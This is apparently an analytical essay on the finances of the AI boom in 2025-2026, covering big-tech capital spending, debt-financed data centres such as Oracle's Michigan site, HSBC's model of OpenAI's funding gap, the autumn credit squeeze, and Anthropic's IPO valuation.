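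Insurance against a rival also differs from fire insurance because the rival buys it too. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, modelled AI as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each company in the model has good reason to spend heavily, yet together they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times when lower prices attract few extra customers. This supports the columnist's claim that the executives aren't delusional, but it doesn't give their shareholders any reassurance.

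The spending also poses a problem for anyone buying the shares, because if it merely protects the business, revenue stays the same while depreciation rises sharply. At 25 times earnings, annual profits are worth 4 per cent of the purchase price, so an investor needs growth to do much better. The insurance argument explains why Alphabet might sensibly build data centres that add nothing to its profits, but not why investors should pay 25 to 30 times earnings for its shares. The column did call those valuations optimistic.

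### Which forecasts have held up

Spending forecasts have mostly been too low. Amazon's February plan was $50bn more than expected, and the company has since added $20bn. Before Microsoft's April results, analysts expected it to spend $152bn, and it now plans to spend $170bn. Even the FT's $660bn total, which was only a tally of the companies' announced plans, was about a tenth too low.

A few spending projections were too high. Microsoft cut its $190bn plan, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and the $745bn in the headline of *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) has fallen by about $5bn at the top of the range. These reductions are small and don't suggest that the companies are less willing to invest. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1tn in 2027. The companies would also find it hard to stop quickly,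 since Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3tn to data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is too early to judge the forecasts of returns. Cloud revenue has grown faster than many sceptics expected, but free cash flow has shrunk much as they feared, and most of the equipment bought in 2026 won't reach the end of its assumed life until 2031 or 2032. Elder's warning about depreciation can be checked sooner, because the charges will start to appear in the accounts as the new data centres open. It isn't yet clear whether his crash column was right about prices. The Nasdaq Composite went on to reach a record in October and had fallen about 12 per cent from it by 5 November, as The Next Web reported, but that doesn't show that a reader who sold in July could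 have bought back for less.

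## Data-centre debt and the value of OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta paid for most of their early AI data centres with their own cash. OpenAI and many of the companies that build for it could not, so the boom came to depend on lenders as well as shareholders. Even those four richer companies have borrowed more. Together with Oracle, they took on $121bn of new debt in 2025, more than four times their average over the previous five years, according to Bank of America figures in Edwards (2025), *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*.

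### How a data centre gets built on borrowed money

Oracle is the tenant of a data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, which it will use to supply OpenAI with computing power.

1. A developer, Related Digital, set up a company whose business is to own the site.
2. Investors put in equity, which earns whatever is left after the lenders have had their money. Blackstone, an investment firm, contributed $2bn.
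3. The site company borrowed the rest by selling $14bn of bonds that pay 7.5 per cent interest and fall due in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale. Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the fund manager PIMCO had bought about $10bn of them.
4. Oracle agreed to rent the site for years. Its rent has to cover the interest and, eventually, the debt. If the company repaid the bonds in equal instalments over 19 years, it would need about $1.4bn a year before Blackstone earned anything.
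5. OpenAI promised to buy computing power from Oracle, which gives Oracle income to pay the rent.

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose money first, because it would still owe the rent. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reported that lenders had demanded changes to the lease so that Oracle would pay even if it did not use all the capacity. The site's investors would lose money only if Oracle also failed to pay and nobody else would lease the building at that rent. If they then had to sell it for $10bn, the equity investors would lose everything and the bondholders would get back about 71 cents on the dollar.

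The arrangement is weaker when the tenant is a "neocloud", a young company that rents out AI computing power. CoreWeave, the best known, signs leases of 15 years or more but sells the capacity to customers such as OpenAI and Microsoft for shorter terms. A customer could honour its contract in full and still bankrupt its supplier by not renewing. Some contracts also let the customer withdraw early. Anthropic can abandon a $45bn deal with Nscale, another neocloud, if a project in West Virginia runs late, according to Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*.

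A company's accounts often don't show clearly how much it has promised to pay. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) described how hyperscalers had begun using "synthetic leases", which reduce the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Bank of England has since put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4tn, including commitments that don't count as debt. The Federal Reserve named pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and banks among those that might bear losses, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026); many people who have never bought an AI share therefore have some money in the boom.

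### The FT counts the debt, and HSBC counts the gap

In late November 2025 the FT put borrowing by companies that supply OpenAI at about $96bn. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30bn, and Blue Owl and the data-centre developer Crusoe another $28bn. Oracle, the developer Vantage and their banks were still discussing the remaining $38bn. On the FT's breakdown, the partners had therefore borrowed $58bn, although Edwards's headline has them "carrying" the whole $96bn.

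Even $96bn was small compared with the $1.4tn of energy and computing power that OpenAI had committed to buy. It also excluded most of what a company like CoreWeave owed in practice. CoreWeave had about $14bn of debt but had also committed to $39bn of future leases, and failing to pay rent can bankrupt a company just as failing to pay interest can.

The same week, Alphaville publicised a more ambitious calculation by HSBC analysts, who had modelled OpenAI's finances to 2030 and found that it would need another $207bn. Alphaville called the company "a money pit with a website on top", and *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) repeated the line. HSBC's assumptions were more favourable to OpenAI than the joke suggests, and more favourable than the company's own reported projections.

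| For 2030 | HSBC | OpenAI's reported projection |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3bn (44% of the world's adults) | 2.6bn |
| Share who pay | 10% | 8.5% |
| Paying users, from those figures | 300m | about 220m |
| Annual revenue | about $213bn | about $200bn |

HSBC also assumed that AI companies would capture 2 per cent of the digital advertising market. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Just $200 Billion Away From Still Losing Money, HSBC Says* puts the bank's revenue forecast at "about $215 billion", while Lichtenberg gives "over $213 billion". The higher figure looks like the same forecast rounded to the nearest $5bn.

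The problem was the cost of computing, which HSBC put at $792bn from late 2025 to 2030. Gizmodo also mentions a data-centre bill of $620bn a year. This must be the later annual bill, once all the capacity OpenAI had ordered was running, because 16 months at that rate would use up the whole $792bn.

The $207bn shortfall depends heavily on how many users pay. HSBC calculated that raising the share of paying users from 10 to 20 per cent could add $194bn of revenue, nearly enough to close the gap, although serving those subscribers would also cost money. The $194bn is probably a total over several years, since earning it in a single year would require about $650 from each of 300m extra subscribers. Because changing this one assumption could remove almost the entire shortfall, the model is better read as a description of how much has to go right than as a forecast of failure. HSBC still called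 AI a "megacycle" and expected OpenAI to lead in revenue.

OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since then. It had expected about $20bn of revenue in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $10bn, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The same report put its adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9bn, so OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

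In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70bn, and for a few weeks its sales seemed to be growing even faster. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full. For example, if a partner sells $100 of access to a model and passes $30 to the lab, one method records $100 of revenue and the other records $30, though the lab receives the same cash either way. By the second method, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November and had barely moved in two months, the Wall Street Journal reported.

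The correction makes HSBC's 2030 forecast of $213bn look much more demanding. To reach it in four years, OpenAI would need to grow by about 44 per cent a year from $50bn, rather than about 32 per cent from $70bn. The higher rate is well below its recent full-year growth, but far above its growth in the autumn.

OpenAI's losses so far make HSBC's warning look reasonable. If OpenAI kept losing $10.9bn a quarter until the end of 2030, it would lose about $185bn in total. That is close to HSBC's $207bn partly by luck, since an adjusted loss isn't the same as cash spent and OpenAI's losses won't stay level. A successful fundraising wouldn't prove HSBC wrong, because the bank said OpenAI would have to find the money, not that investors would refuse to provide it.

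OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so there is no daily price to show whether Alphaville's post changed investors' minds. But Fortune and Gizmodo both picked up the story from the FT.

### Blue Owl and the Michigan site

Three weeks later the FT did seem to move a share price. On 17 December 2025 it reported that Blue Owl, a longtime partner of Oracle, would not fund the Michigan data centre, then expected to cost $10bn. Oracle's shares fell about 5 per cent. The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose to its highest since 2009, according to *The AI land grab just hit a wall*, a fund manager's commentary. Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl was not involved but described this as a change of partner and denied that the project was in trouble.

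The clearest case of the FT's AI coverage affecting investors was a news report that Blue Owl would not put equity into the project. Oracle's shareholders sold shares in response.

Investors were already inclined to sell, though. Oracle's shares ended that day 45 per cent below their September high, and the 5 per cent drop accounts for only about a fifteenth of that loss. The shares had also slumped the week before, when Oracle reported a jump in its spending. The cost of default insurance had more than doubled between late September and late November. The FT's report probably explains the timing of the December fall, but it came late in a decline that had other causes.

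Later events in Michigan support most of the report. Bisnow, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Blue Owl had considered investing and "backed out over the winter". Negotiations with other investors went on for months. Blackstone put in half of what it had first considered, and Bank of America replaced a planned construction loan with a bond sale. In January, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that lenders were charging Oracle-linked projects up to 4.5 percentage points more than the usual rate. On $14bn of debt, that would add up to $630m a year in interest.

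Some of the delay came from a land-use dispute rather than Oracle's finances. Local officials had at first rejected the change in land use, and Blackstone paused its talks until the developer reached an agreement with the township.

The data centre went ahead, contrary to what some readers may have inferred from the FT's report. The financing closed on 30 April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the developer's lawyers, and by then the project was worth $16bn. Oracle (2026) announced on 1 June that more than 700 tradespeople were working on the site. Oracle was right that it could find another partner, and that the partner might be Blackstone, but it said less about the terms. The FT was right that money for Oracle's projects was getting harder to find, and lenders charged Oracle more as a result.

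### Credit tightens in the autumn of 2026

Companies kept borrowing in the first half of 2026 even though lenders were nervous. Businesses around the world issued $113bn of AI-related debt in June. By September the monthly total had dropped to $23bn, and no company sold investment-grade AI bonds in the US that month, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 高's *9月AI债发行突然"踩刹车"*.

On 18 October the FT reported that "America's $10tn AI infrastructure boom is starting to fray". The $10tn is the expected spending from 2025 to 2032, according to 环球网's *10万亿美元AI狂欢成美国隐忧* (2026). The FT cited the data firm RegLayer, which had counted at least 47 large projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or authorities had blocked, during the year. Analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35 per cent of planned American data centres were credible. One executive told the paper that "it's much harder today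 to finance a data centre".

The companies in difficulty were mostly those with the weakest finances. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, had signed contracts worth $430bn in future revenue, mainly with OpenAI, but it needed $174bn to fulfil them and had not finished any data centres. It paused its stock market flotation. One of CoreWeave's bonds fell so far that it yielded more than 15 per cent a year. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational, and its shares recovered somewhat after Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended the company.

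Banks struggled to sell on an $18bn loan for another Oracle-linked data centre, in New Mexico. Yam News (2026) reported in *AI債務市場急凍* that the loan was quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, so selling all of it would have cost the banks between $1.6bn and $2bn. The rating agency S&P had already cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July. Blue Owl's caution about Oracle ten months earlier now looks sensible, even though investors did buy the Michigan bonds.

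The FT probably had little influence on prices here, because CoreWeave's shares had already lost almost a quarter of their value in the week before its report appeared. Hoffman (2026) had described lenders' growing fear on 15 October in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, and Axios and the New York Times had also reported it before the FT. The FT did gather evidence on delays and local opposition that an investor might have missed.

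Morgan Stanley saw September as a pause in borrowing, a less gloomy view than "starting to fray". Companies had borrowed early in the year, raising $466bn in nine months, compared with $216bn in the whole of 2025. Higher interest rates were forcing developers to renegotiate some deals, and permits and politics were holding up others. The bank expected borrowing to pick up in the fourth quarter, but not to return to its earlier pace.

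It seems to have been right about that. EconoTimes reported an estimate of $599bn for the year by late November. If the estimate covers the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's, companies borrowed about $133bn in two months, nearly three times September's rate. However, definitions vary, and other measures for the year run from $570bn to $680bn.

The recovery also favoured strong borrowers. In the last week of October the technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars, while yields on some other AI debt reached double figures, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. The FT's choice of verb fits this split fairly well. Alphabet could still borrow easily, but a neocloud with one big customer and an unfinished building could not. Much of OpenAI's planned capacity depends on these weaker companies.

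### What is Anthropic worth?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, gave investors the first price for an AI lab that anyone could check. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, in the middle of the credit scare. John Foley of Lex joined Robert Armstrong on the Financial Times' Unhedged to discuss why the company was so hard to value, in an episode called "How much is Anthropic really worth?"

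Anthropic's prospectus helps to explain the difficulty. The company's revenue rose from $386m in 2024 to $4.6bn in 2025, and then to $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974m on revenue of $11.6bn. These figures deserve some caution because they come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the filing. Anthropic also counts sales through partners in full, which makes its revenue look larger than OpenAI's would on the corrected basis.

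A company whose sales have more than doubled in three months can justify almost any price if the growth continues long enough. At $1.3tn, Anthropic would cost about 28 times its annualised second-quarter revenue. It would have to earn $52bn a year for that price to equal 25 times profit. At a 25 per cent profit margin, that would require $208bn of revenue, which is 4.5 times the second-quarter rate and close to the revenue HSBC expected OpenAI to have in 2030. Both labs may reach that level, but they are competing for many of the same customers.

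Past losses are also a poor guide. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports a loss of $42bn for 2025 and calls the company "nowhere near profitable". Even at twice the year's revenue, computing would have cost about $9bn, so it can't explain most of that loss. Much of the rest was probably accounting charges that used no cash. One profitable quarter makes "nowhere near" hard to defend, though it doesn't settle the matter.

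Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, joked that analysts who valued the company at $1tn and those who valued it at $1.5tn probably differed by half a point in their assumed rate of perpetual growth. But if they discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, raising perpetual growth from 3 to 3.5 per cent adds only about 8 per cent to the value, far less than the 50 per cent gap between the two valuations. Phalippou's larger complaint, that nobody can forecast the industry five years ahead, is much harder to answer.

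Before Anthropic's shares began trading, investors had talked of a $2tn valuation, but by mid-November their estimates ranged from $1.1tn to $1.5tn, according to The Irish Times' *Why Anthropic's IPO is nothing like Google's* (2026). The lower estimates followed Nvidia's troubles and a wider fall in AI shares.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Tangermann put the company's value at more than $1.3tn that day, while Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, put it briefly above $2tn. The difference is probably due partly to the higher opening price, but mainly to some share counts including shares that employees and investors will receive later.

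The next day Anthropic's shares traded at around $86, and on 24 November they fell below the offer price. *Anthropic's IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026), a column by the Irish Times itself rather than an FT piece, had just argued that a surge of new share issues could mean markets were overpriced. The shares fell as low as $73.85 that week. By 30 November they had risen 44 per cent from that low to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They reached a record on 4 December, while Nvidia's shares were falling.

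Two weeks of trading can't show whether Anthropic is worth $1tn or $2tn. Buyers at $83 were in profit after first being down 11 per cent, while buyers at the opening price were down by a third within days. People investing their own money agreed so little that "hard to value" was a fair description.
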